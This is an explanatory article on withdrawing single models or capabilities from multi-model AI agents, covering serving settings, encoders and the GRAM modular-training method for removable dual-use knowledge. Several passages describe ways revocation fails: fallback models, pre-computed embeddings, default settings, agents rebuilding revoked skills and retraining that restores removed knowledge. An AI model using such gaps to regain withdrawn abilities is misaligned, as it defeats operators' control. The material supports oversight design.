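# Selective Revocation of Individual Models Within an AI Agent

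## What a composite agent contains and what it means to revoke one model

Selective revocation means withdrawing the permission or means to use one component of an AI agent while the agent's other components stay in service. An AI agent is software that takes a task, usually in ordinary language, and works out at run time which steps will complete it. Many agents contain several models, such as one that turns speech into text, one that interprets images, and one that plans and writes the replies. A company that wants its agent to stop interpreting images but keep processing speech and replying must withdraw the vision model and leave the rest running. The alternative is agent-level governance, in which people use rules and switches to approve, monitor or stop the agent as a whole.

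A component is any separately identifiable part of an agent: a model, a part of a model, a tool or a memory store. A composite agent, such as a telephone or desk assistant, is one whose behaviour comes from several models and tools working together. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, describes the usual design of such agents as a cascade of three models, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the caller, a language model chooses what to do and say, and a speech synthesiser voices the reply. Agents that also see, remember and check their own output need more than three models.

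### A visitor desk with six models

One example of a composite agent is an assistant at the reception desk of an office building. It has a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker and six models: a vision model, a speech recogniser, a language model that plans, a speech synthesiser, an embedding model that searches memory, and a safety classifier. A visitor puts a box on the desk and says, "I'm seeing Dr Okafor at three. Can I leave this here?"

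The microphone sends the sound to the speech recogniser, which passes only text to the rest of the agent. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text interface discards tone of voice and overlapping speech unless the designer encodes them separately.

The embedding model receives the text and returns a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. A search program compares this vector, q, with the stored vector, d, of each record in the agent's memory, which holds the staff directory, the day's appointments and the rules on deliveries. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. The planner receives the best matches as text.

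The planner now has the visitor's words, the matching records and a list of tools. The words don't identify "this", so the planner calls the vision model with a camera frame and a question. The vision model returns a short description of a sealed cardboard box with a courier label. The planner looks up the appointment in the calendar, sends Dr Okafor a message and drafts a reply directing the visitor to the post room. The safety classifier receives the request and the draft, and returns a verdict. If the draft passes, the speech synthesiser turns it into audio for the loudspeaker.

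The example is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (Fonseka, Bandara and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built for a university department. The robot checks the sound from its microphone array for speech in 30-millisecond slices. After 25 consecutive silent slices, it sends the partial recording for transcription, and after 40 it treats the speaker as finished. An embedding model then compares the question with a stored list of common questions. If the match is close enough, the robot gives a ready-made answer, which takes 3.14 seconds on average. Otherwise a language model answers, which takes 4.58 seconds. Face recognition runs on the robot's own processor while an external server handles the conversation.

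Two other systems have features the receptionist lacks. *ARIS* (Datta, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a social robot whose planner selects among speech, vision and movement functions. The robot runs its image-describing model only when a request needs it. NVIDIA's *How to Build a Voice Agent with RAG and Safety Guardrails* describes a voice agent that combines six models and passes every answer through a safety model before returning it.

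| Visitor-desk assistant | Fonseka and colleagues | Datta and colleagues | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | SCRFD and ArcFace (faces only) | Grok-2-Vision, plus a separate module that re-identifies people | Nemotron Nano VL (describes stored images) |
| Speech recogniser | FasterWhisper | Whisper-large-v3 | Nemotron Speech ASR |
| Language model | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 2 | Nemotron 3 Nano |
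| Speech synthesiser | MeloTTS | none listed | none listed |
| Embedding model | a sentence-transformer model | OpenAI Embeddings | Llama Nemotron Embed VL |
| Safety classifier | none listed | none listed | Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard |

### Model, tool, capability, agent

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds the boundary between a model and a system unclear in many of them. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them. Under this definition, prompts, settings and the database behind a memory search are not part of the model, because they contain no trained parameters.

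They also count several trained parts as one model when the parts produce a single result together and cannot produce it on their own. An adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model to adjust its behaviour, belongs to the model it adjusts. The visitor desk's safety classifier is a separate model because it can classify any text from any source. The rule suits law and documentation but is less suited to revocation, because an operator may be able to detach an adapter and leave the rest of the model working, so a component is sometimes smaller than a model.

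A tool is a function that the agent can call to fetch information or to act, such as the calendar lookup at the visitor desk. A component can be both a model and a tool, because "tool" describes how the agent uses it, not what it consists of. The desk's vision model is also a tool, because the planner calls it when a request requires sight. The speech recogniser is a model but not a tool, because it processes everything the microphone picks up, whatever the planner does. NVIDIA's documentation for its voice agent makes the same distinction between knowledge base searches, which the agent chooses when to run, and safety checks, which are always on.

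A capability is a kind of task that the agent can perform, whichever components supply it. Capabilities and models do not correspond one to one. In the robot that Datta and colleagues built, Grok 2 both selects the actions and writes the conversation, so withdrawing it removes both capabilities. The robot receptionist, by contrast, can answer common questions from a stored list without the language model, so withdrawing that model would narrow its ability to answer questions without ending it.

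The agent is the whole assembly, which *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes as a language model that decides the next step, a set of tools, and internal guardrails. The paper also stresses that two runs of the same agent on the same task may follow different paths. In regulators' terms, an agent is an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models integrated with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use. Similarly, under Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

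### Revoking, disabling, pausing, replacing, unlearning

Revocation is an act in which someone with authority withdraws either permission (the vision model may no longer run at this desk) or means (the vision model no longer receives camera frames). The term comes from law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a private-law framework for AI agents, cites the common-law rule that a principal ends an agency relationship by revoking the agent's authority. Under the contracts it proposes, the revocation instrument determines the legal status of anything the agent attempts after the trigger event, whichever technical control stopped the agent. The paper deals with authority over an entire agent, and selective revocation applies the same idea to one component.

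A component is disabled when it is not running or when the system rejects calls to it. This can happen without revocation, as when the camera overheats. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026), a formal study of agents whose parts change while they run, gives an example from the Pi coding agent. A test program registers a tool that repeats text, disables it and enables it again. While the tool is disabled, the system rejects direct calls to it, but its definition stays loaded throughout. In the study's logic, disabling the tool changes a single true-or-false value and leaves the action in the agent's description.

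A model can also be revoked without being disabled, which is the more worrying mismatch. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems that mark outdated facts as invalid but keep them in storage. None enforced the mark by default, and agents went on to act on revoked policies. The study covered stored facts, not models, but the same problem can arise when a settings file reads "vision: revoked" while the camera feed is still live. Someone has to connect the decision to revoke a model to the mechanism that disables it. The place where this happens, called the enforcement point, may be a sensor, a server or a key.

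An operator who pauses a component disables it but intends to resume it, and so keeps its settings and stored state. For example, an operator might pause the visitor desk's vision model while a cleaner works in the lobby.

Replacing a component puts a different one in the same role. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes a prototype whose builders can replace the speech interface, the monitoring policy or the agent doing the work without changing the others. Replacing a model withdraws it but preserves the capability. This solves the problem for a company whose vision model has a bug, but not for a visitor who objects to the camera, because the new model processes the same images.

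Unlearning changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it no longer holds some knowledge or skill, whereas revocation leaves the weights unchanged. The desk's vision model can describe a box as well the day after its withdrawal as the day before, if anyone sends it a picture. *OBLIVION* (2026), a study of agents that lose a skill, makes the same distinction. It tests whether a deployed agent can rebuild a revoked skill from material left in its surroundings, such as archives, memory and old helper programs, rather than whether the weights have forgotten anything. An agent can fail that test even when every revoked entry is gone from its registry.

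### Who revokes, and why

Five parties may want one model out of the visitor desk, and they want it for different reasons.

- A user may object on grounds of privacy. *When to Say "Hi"* (2025) reports on a museum robot with a camera in its head and two wide-angle cameras at its sides. Visitors had to press a red buzzer to consent to data processing before they entered its interaction area. A visitor to the office might accept the microphone and refuse the camera, and a single buzzer has no setting for that.

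- A deployer, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, may find a model faulty or too expensive. The robot receptionist identified people correctly 89.7% of the time in tests with up to four people in view, and most of its errors came with rapid movement, blocked views or poor light. A busy lobby has plenty of each. Its owner could reasonably drop face recognition and keep the conversation.

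- A vendor that supplies a model may discover a security flaw in it. How far the vendor can act alone depends on where the model runs. Zhou, Lu and colleagues, in *Analysis of Architecture Options for Foundation-Model-Based Agents*, note that a builder who relies entirely on outside models and services gives up control over how those models develop. NVIDIA's voice agent is a mixture: its speech, embedding, reranking and safety models run on the builder's own machine, while the reasoning models run on NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA could switch off the hosted models itself, but would need the builder's cooperation to stop a local copy.

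- A licensor, who holds the rights in a model's weights or code, may withdraw them because the licence has expired or the deployer has broken its terms. The licensor's interest covers every copy of the weights, including backups that no agent is using.

- A government may order a withdrawal. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, and OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point to a gap in that remedy: the restriction applied to the service, while the data at issue may already have been embedded in the model.

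These parties want different things. The visitor objects to the camera, and would object whichever model processed the pictures. A vendor with a security flaw is concerned with one version of one model, and would be content for the desk to keep processing images with a patched version. A government may object to a practice, such as identifying people by their faces, that involves several components.

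### At which level should the switch act?

Suppose a visitor asks the robot receptionist to stop recognising faces. One network (SCRFD) finds the faces in each frame, and another (ArcFace) turns each face into 512 numbers for comparison with a database of known people. Revoking ArcFace alone would leave the robot able to detect visitors but not identify them. Revoking both networks, or disconnecting the camera, would also stop it from turning its eyes towards the person speaking. Shutting down the whole robot would meet the request too, but it would end the conversation.

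In the robot that Datta and colleagues built, revoking a model by name could miss a function the operator meant to stop. The specification lists one vision model, Grok-2-Vision, which describes images on demand. A separate module reads the same camera stream and assigns each person a face identifier by majority vote over 15 frames. If an operator revoked "the vision model", the descriptions would stop, but the robot would continue to recognise people.

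The number of agents in a system depends on where one draws the boundary around an agent. In *Dr. AGENTONOMICS*, Pan and Knoll (2026) call their teaching system one agent although it has several components, because a single agent and a multi-agent system can be two levels of description of the same thing. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports a practical consequence from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who cites the observation that stopping an agent may require intervening on each of its sub-agents.

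Granularity is the question of whether a switch should act on part of a model, a whole model, a capability, a sensor or the entire agent. The builder's earlier choices limit the options. Xu and colleagues observe that distinct components can allow an operator to disable or replace an unsafe one, whereas closer integration makes it harder to reduce the agent's functions in a controlled way.

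## Which models can be separated from the rest

Whether an operator can withdraw one model and keep the others depends on how the builder joined them. In a pipeline, separate models pass text to one another. Other builders connect a language model to encoders, which are networks that turn images or sound into internal numbers the model can process. A few recent models have no encoders and take text, images and sound into a single network. An operator can easily withdraw vision from a pipeline and can usually withdraw it from a language model with encoders. With a single network, the operator can only stop images from reaching it.

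### Separate models that exchange text

The visitor desk is a pipeline that could lose either speech model and still serve visitors, because a keyboard can replace speech input and a screen can replace speech output. The remaining models wouldn't need retraining, because none of the models uses another's internal numbers. The planner is harder to do without, because the agent would then have only what its builder prepared in advance, such as the robot receptionist's stored answers.

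Many builders keep a list of which model handles which task, and an operator can withdraw a model by editing that list. aisdk's *set_capability_model* (2026) documents a function for doing this in a software kit for the R programming language. The function takes the name of a capability, such as `vision.inspect`, and the model that should supply it. A developer can leave ordinary chat to a cheap text model, assign image inspection to a model that accepts pictures, and assign image generation to a third. Naming a different model replaces the old one, and passing NULL, R's empty value, clears the assignment. The function also returns the previous model, so a program can save it and restore it with one more line.

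If one model handles both image inspection and chat, clearing `vision.inspect` leaves the model in use for chat. To remove it entirely, the operator has to find every route that leads to it.

The builder also has to decide what happens to a request for a capability with no route. The request can fail, or it can go to a fallback, the component that takes over when another is withdrawn. If the fallback is the default chat model and that model accepts images, as many chat models do, the agent will continue to interpret pictures after its operator has removed "the vision model". The visitor desk would have the same problem if its planner were Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that accepts both text and images.

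### Encoders attached to a language model

A language model works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. To handle images, it needs them converted into lists of the same length. *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B* (Grootendorst) explains how most of Google's Gemma 4 models do this. The software cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a vision encoder compares the patches with one another and produces an embedding for each. The model then pools these embeddings in blocks of three by three, so that each result covers 48 by 48 pixels. A small layer called a connector converts the results to the length the language model expects, and the language model receives them along with the word embeddings. An audio encoder processes sound in a similar way.

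The encoder is a separate block of weights with a single output, so an operator can leave it out. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* describes a model for phones, tablets and laptops whose parameters fall into four groups: text, visual, audio and per-layer embeddings, which supply extra data to each layer of the model. A developer can skip the visual or audio group when loading the model. For example, an app could load everything except the visual group, and it would be able to transcribe speech but not process a photograph.

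The smaller version of Gemma 3n, E2B, normally loads over 5 billion parameters, but skipping and caching reduce this to an effective 1.91 billion in memory. Skipping accounts for only part of that reduction of more than 3 billion, because caching moves the per-layer embeddings to fast local storage, where the model still uses them. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) identifies the vision encoder as MobileNet-V5-300M. Its name suggests that it has about 300 million parameters, roughly a tenth of the reduction. Gemma 3n also contains a smaller complete model nested inside the larger one, but both accept images and sound, so switching to the smaller one removes neither ability.

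Google documents parameter skipping as a way to save memory, not as a security control. A program can load the skipped parameters later, while the model is running, if the device has room for them. This is useful to a developer whose app needs vision only occasionally, but less reassuring to a user who asked for vision to be withdrawn. The visual parameters may still be stored on the device, and the app can load them again without notifying anyone.

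Most of the newer Gemma 4 family has the same structure. According to Google, the vision encoder has 150 million parameters in the small models, E2B and E4B, and 550 million in the medium-sized ones. The two small models also have an audio encoder with 300 million parameters.

A company can turn off vision in MiniCPM-o 4.5 and keep speech on. OpenBMB's *MiniCPMO45 Model Module Details* lists six sub-modules: a language model, a vision encoder, a module that compresses the vision encoder's output, an audio encoder, a layer that adapts the audio encoder's output for the language model, and a speech generator. Three settings, `init_vision`, `init_audio` and `init_tts`, turn vision, audio input and speech output on or off independently. For an audio-only model, the usage notes in OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-o 4.5* say to set `init_vision` to false.

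All three settings default to true, so restarting the agent with a script that omits the vision setting turns vision back on. The settings also control encoders rather than files. MiniCPM-o splits a video into frames for the vision encoder and audio segments for the audio encoder, so turning vision off blocks the frames but not the soundtrack. A company that wants to keep video out altogether also needs a rule about files.

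A language model that has been trained to use images stays changed after the encoder is removed. OpenBMB built MiniCPM-o 4.5 on Qwen3-8B, a text model, and trained the combined model end to end. According to its model card, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scores lower than Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (77.0 versus 81.7), and higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems (81.1 versus 69.4). Differences that large, in both directions, suggest that training changed the language model itself. An operator who turns off vision therefore has a model that differs from the original Qwen3-8B and needs its own tests.

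An encoder switch also gives only coarse control, because one encoder serves many capabilities. Alibaba's Qwen team lists speech recognition, speech translation, music analysis and the description of background sounds among the uses of its Qwen3-Omni model, and all of them need audio input. A visitor might accept transcription but object to software that judges mood from tone of voice. In a pipeline, the builder can respect that preference by choosing a recogniser that outputs plain text. With an attached audio encoder, the language model receives a representation of the sound itself, so the switch can only allow all of these uses or block them all.

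### Loading a multimodal model without its vision

Operators usually run published models through serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. Several serving programs can now load a multimodal model (one that accepts more than text) without its vision component.

vLLM is a widely used open-source example. It limits how many images, videos and audio clips a single request may contain, and vLLM's *Conserving Memory* explains that a limit of zero disables that kind of input completely. One of its examples runs Gemma 3 27B on text alone. A broader option, `--language-model-only`, sets every limit to zero. For the much larger Qwen3.5, vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* states that this option skips loading the vision encoder, which frees memory for the model's record of the conversations in progress. Three of the five configurations that vLLM verified for the model use the option,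 all of them to serve more text at once.

Options for loading a model without its vision component are fairly new. In *Omitting the vision stack for gemma3?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user asked how to do this with Gemma 3 and was told that vLLM had no way to load only the language model, but that one was being considered.

An operator who wants vision off and speech on can't use `--language-model-only`, because it also blocks audio. The operator has to set the limit for each kind of input separately. vLLM's source code shows that any kind without a stated limit gets a default of 999 items per request. If a model accepts video and the operator sets only images to zero, the model can still receive video.

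An agent may still be able to interpret images after its vision encoder is removed, because vLLM's `enable_mm_embeds` option lets a caller send embeddings that an encoder has already computed on another machine. If the operator sets the image limit to zero and turns this option on, vLLM does not load the encoder into memory but still accepts image embeddings. An auditor who checked which models were loaded would find no vision encoder, yet the agent could answer questions about photographs. The option is off by default, and vLLM warns operators to enable it only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape can crash the program.

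Some operators run the encoder as a separate process. Qualcomm's *Multimodality Support with vLLM* describes a setup with one stage that encodes images and another that runs the language model. An operator could stop the encoding stage alone, much as in a pipeline, but the two stages exchange embeddings rather than text, so only an encoder that produces compatible embeddings can replace the old one. Qualcomm also offers a `disable_multimodal` setting that makes Llama 4 Scout, a multimodal model from Meta, text-only. The stated benefit is that the model can handle requests in larger batches.

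llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers, separates the parts more visibly. The component that handles images and sound sits outside the core program, and llama.cpp's developers give faster, independent development as a reason for the split. A user can supply that component as a file of its own, next to the file that holds the language model. The llama.cpp documentation gives one option, `--no-mmproj`, for loading a model without the component, and another, `--mmproj`, for naming the file to use. An operator could go further and delete the file, which no change of settings would undo. But `--no-mmproj` disables images and audio together, so it is no help to someone who wants to keep speech.

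Most of these options exist to save memory or to serve more requests. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models across many machines, is an exception. It rejects requests that contain media unless the operator starts it with `--enable-multimodal`, and NVIDIA documents this requirement as a security measure. Dynamo's default is safer for a revocation because vision stays off if an operator forgets the option during a restart, whereas forgetting the relevant option in vLLM turns vision back on.

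### Turning off the voice

Speech output can be separated from a language model in the same way. Qwen3-Omni has three stages, which vLLM (2026) calls Thinker, Talker and Code2Wav. The Thinker takes in text, images, audio and video and generates a text reply. The Talker uses the Thinker's internal activations to produce codes for sound, which Code2Wav turns into audio. Without the Talker and Code2Wav, the model can still take in speech and reply in text.

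At least four parties can make that choice:

- The person or program that sends a request can ask for text only. vLLM reads the choice from a field in the request, so the next request can ask for speech again.

- A developer who loads the model directly can call `disable_talker()`. Qwen estimates that this saves about 10 GB of graphics memory, and any later request for audio has to be refused.

- The operator of a server can start it in a text-only mode. SGLang, another serving program, has such a mode, and the server still accepts every kind of input. Callers can't get speech from it whatever they ask for.

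- The publisher can leave the Talker out of the release. Qwen did this with the Thinking version of the model, which contains only the Thinker.

A visitor at the desk would notice no difference between these four, but they differ in who can bring the voice back. A text-only request doesn't prevent anyone from restoring it, and a server setting prevents callers but not the operator. Even the publisher's omission is weak in this case, because anyone can download Qwen's Instruct version, which includes the Talker.

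Customers of a hosted model have less choice. Alibaba Cloud documents a newer model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which customers reach over the internet. They can choose what to send it, but only the provider can decide which parts of the model to load.

### One network for every input

Gemma 4 12B accepts text, images and audio, like the smaller E2B and E4B, but has no encoders. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains that separate encoders add delay and use more memory. Google replaced them with a thin layer that converts raw input to the length the language model needs, and trained the language model to do the rest of the encoders' work.

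That layer does very little. For images, the model takes patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is a list of 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers. A single matrix converts this into the list of 3,840 numbers that the language model expects. The matrix has 6,912 × 3,840 entries, or about 26.5 million. Two tables record each patch's horizontal and vertical position in the picture. Each has 1,120 × 3,840 entries, which adds about 8.6 million in total. The sum is close to the 35 million parameters that Grootendorst reports for the whole image layer, compared with 550 million for the vision encoder in Gemma 4 31B.

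The layer also processes each patch in isolation. It can't relate one part of a picture to another, so it can't recognise a box or a face. The language model does both, using the same weights it uses for text.

Audio needs even less. The software cuts the sound into 40-millisecond slices. At 16,000 samples a second, each slice holds 640 numbers, and one more matrix, with about 2.5 million entries, converts them to 3,840. By comparison, the audio encoder in the small Gemma 4 models has 305 million parameters by Grootendorst's count.

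An operator can still stop Gemma 4 12B from receiving pictures. vLLM's *Google/gemma-4-12B-it* recommends image and audio limits of zero for text-only work, and an operator could keep speech by setting only the image and video limits to zero. Blocking the camera or filtering requests before they reach the model would have the same effect. None of these measures removes any visual skill from the network, because no separate block of weights holds it.

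An engineer could also leave out the image layer. Modular's serving software already runs the model on text alone because its developers haven't yet implemented that layer, which shows that the language model can run without it. But this is a poor example of how to revoke a model, since an ordinary software update could restore vision without anyone having decided to. Removing the visual skill itself would mean changing the shared weights or starting from a network trained to have removable modules.

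The single network also makes it harder for an operator to manage capabilities separately. Grootendorst notes that developers who fine-tune a Gemma 4 model (train it further on their own examples) usually adjust the language model and leave the encoders unchanged. In Gemma 4 12B, the language model also processes images and audio, so fine-tuning it to transcribe a local accent may change how it interprets pictures. The developer would have to test both.

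If the operator is trustworthy and only wants the agent to stop processing pictures, an input limit on Gemma 4 12B works as well as leaving out E4B's encoder. Leaving out the encoder gives slightly more protection against someone quietly turning vision back on, because that person needs the encoder's weights as well as access to the settings. The protection is small when the weights are public, as Gemma's are. A builder who expects to withdraw vision one day can still choose E4B over the 12B model and accept a less capable agent.

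The table compares the designs, with attached speech output in a row of its own because different people control it.

| Design | What an operator can remove | What stays in the weights | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models that exchange text | Any one model, or the route to it | Everything the withdrawn model learned, plus any vision the planner has of its own | Anyone who can edit the agent's routes or code |
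| Encoders attached to a language model | The vision or audio encoder, when the model loads | What the language model learned from images and sound; the stored file may also still hold the encoder | Anyone who can change the loading settings and has the encoder's weights |
| Speech output attached to a language model | The speech generator | The language model's ability to accept speech and write replies | The caller, if each request sets the output; otherwise whoever loads the model or runs the server |
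| One network for all inputs | Only the inputs, or the thin layer that admits them | All visual and audio processing | Anyone who can change the input limits, or restore the thin layer |

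## Training a single network so that a capability can be removed

A developer can make a capability removable by reserving a block of weights for it during training. Deleting the block later removes the capability and keeps the rest of the network. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a method of this kind, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They designed it for dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful purposes. For example, a vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology, while most other users don't.

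The standard alternative is data filtering, in which the developer leaves virology out of the training text. A filtered model never learns the subject, so nobody can extract that knowledge from it. But the developer has to train a separate model for every combination of subjects, which is too expensive for the largest models. GRAM is meant to produce all the combinations from one training run.

### How GRAM controls what each block learns

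Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which relates the words of a text to one another, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each word separately. GRAM keeps the original MLP block, now called the core, and adds several auxiliary modules beside it. An auxiliary module is a small block of weights that holds one capability, so that an operator can switch it off. The output of the widened block is a sum:

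h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in), for i from 1 to N

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the block, E_1 is the core, and E_2 to E_N are the modules. Each m_i is a switch with the value 0 or 1, and m_1 is always 1 because the core never turns off. If E_2 is the virology module and the only module turned on, the output is E_1(h_in) + E_2(h_in). To revoke virology, the operator sets m_2 to 0 in every layer or deletes the weights of E_2. Anyone who controls the serving program can turn the switch back on, but restoring deleted weights requires a copy of them.

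Ordinary training would spread virology knowledge across the whole network, even with added modules, so GRAM restricts what each block can learn from. For each batch of training text, the model predicts the next words, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In GRAM, the batch's subject label determines which blocks are used for the prediction and which ones the program adjusts.

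| Batch | Share of such batches | Blocks that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 1 − p_cr | Core | Core and shared weights |
| General text | p_cr | Core and one random module | Core, shared weights and that module |
| Virology text | 1 − p_as | Core and virology module | Virology module only |
| Virology text | p_as | Core and virology module | Virology module, core and shared weights |

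The attention blocks are among the shared weights and have no removable part. The developer chooses two probabilities, p_as ("auxiliary spread") and p_cr ("core robustness"). Raising p_as lets the core learn more from specialist text, which improves performance but weakens isolation. Raising p_cr trains the core more often with a module switched on.

In their main experiments, Roland and colleagues froze the general weights for only 70% of the specialist batches in a small test with stories and 50% in a larger one with scientific papers, so by design the general weights are still trained on some virology text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which the general weights are frozen whenever virology text arrives.

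### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly near the end, so the same difference in loss can represent very different amounts of training. To make results comparable, they convert each loss into an amount of training.

They first train a baseline, an ordinary model that learns from all the data, and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They fit a curve to these points, L(s) = A(s + s_0)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps and A, s_0 and α are constants. Running the curve backwards, written L⁻¹, gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. The compute ratio of another model on that subject is:

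CR = L⁻¹(loss of the other model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000. The GRAM model's compute ratio on virology is then 0.6. A model that matches the finished baseline has a ratio of 1, and a better one has a ratio above 1.

A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 40% of the knowledge is gone. If α were 0.1 and s_0 were zero, for example, the loss would be only about 5% higher than the baseline's. A removed subject also can't realistically score 0, because general text teaches grammar and much of the vocabulary that virology papers use. The fairest comparison is with a filtered model's score.

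### Removing aliens from children's stories

The smallest experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave each of four topics, including "Alien Encounters" and "A Deadline or Time Limit", its own module and treated the other 44 as general text. They trained a GRAM model with 26 million parameters and compared it with five filtered models, one trained on only the general stories and four trained on the general stories plus one of the four topics.

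They also checked whether someone could bring back a removed topic. They retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 short samples from each removed topic and measured the loss again. The table gives average compute ratios. Higher is better in the first two columns of figures, and lower is better in the last two.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
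|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. Turning a module off also changed the stories the model wrote. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside. With the alien module on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote a coherent story with no alien, in which Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields.

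Roland and colleagues also varied the two probabilities on the same stories. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also increased the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 by itself and 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never processed general text. With p_cr at 1, the core scored only 0.79 by itself, because it had come to depend on the modules. A developer who wants to be able to withdraw a module therefore has to train the network with the module off some of the time.

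The method also worked with more modules. As the number of separate topics grew from 4 to 20, performance on general stories stayed at about 0.88. Removal became slightly weaker, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

A more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp had about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total. Lisp stood in for a company's specialised code. The general data included papers on other subjects in the same format, so that a module couldn't score well just by learning that format.

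GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. It also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did when the attacker had roughly half a million tokens of each removed subject. That is a modest amount of data for an attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

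An operator can also turn a module down instead of off. Roland and colleagues replaced the 0-or-1 switch with a weight that could take any value in between. As they raised the weight, the compute ratio for virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while performance on general text stayed flat.

Real training data rarely has complete labels, so another test, using models with 400 million parameters, removed the labels from half the data. The filtered model learned from unlabelled virology papers as if they were general text, so it scored 0.85 on removed subjects. GRAM used every module to predict and learn from unlabelled text, and it scored 0.60 on removed subjects. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

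This probably happened because the labelled papers had already made the virology module good at virology, so it absorbed most of what the network learned from the unlabelled papers. Roland and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology in a novel or a forum post.

The final experiment trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects, and retraining restored less. But Roland and colleagues note that these results are relative, and that a larger model still predicts a removed subject better than a smaller one in absolute terms.

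Part of the improved resistance to retraining also comes from the test's design. The attacker always had the same half-million tokens per subject, which was about 22% of the subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, so the attack became weaker relative to the training as the models grew. The results for the two largest sizes come from a single run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the kept subject was unusually high because the team had changed how it combined updates without adjusting another setting.

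### Low-rank adapters as switches

A low-rank adapter leaves a model's own weights unchanged. The developer adds the product of two thin matrices alongside a large weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. In the 800-million-parameter model, a 1,600-by-6,400 matrix has about 10.2 million entries. A rank-128 adapter for it consists of a 1,600-by-128 matrix and a 128-by-6,400 matrix, which together have about 1 million entries. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

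Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text alone, then trained one adapter per subject. Since the base never learned from the specialist text, removing an adapter worked about as well as filtering. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, adapters and GRAM performed similarly overall, but adapters are easier to adopt because a developer can add one to an existing model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a related method, deleting an adapter to remove an unwanted behaviour from models of up to 32 billion parameters.

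Adapters did worse on every subject, including general text, when all four were on at once, whereas GRAM's virology score was the same with one module on as with four. This matters for selective revocation because an operator normally wants to withdraw one capability and keep several. A deployment that needs only one specialism at a time could use adapters without this problem.

The cause is unclear. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM modules in the shape of low-rank adapters, they performed much like the original modules, so the difference seems to come from how the blocks learn rather than from their shape. Adapters were no better than filtering in the half-labelled test either, scoring 0.85 on removed subjects, because the base model learned from the unlabelled specialist text.

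### Unlearning after training

A developer who made no preparations can try to remove a capability with further training. The method in the stories table, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. It lowered the compute ratio for removed topics to 0.84, but brief retraining brought the ratio back to 0.98, so MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

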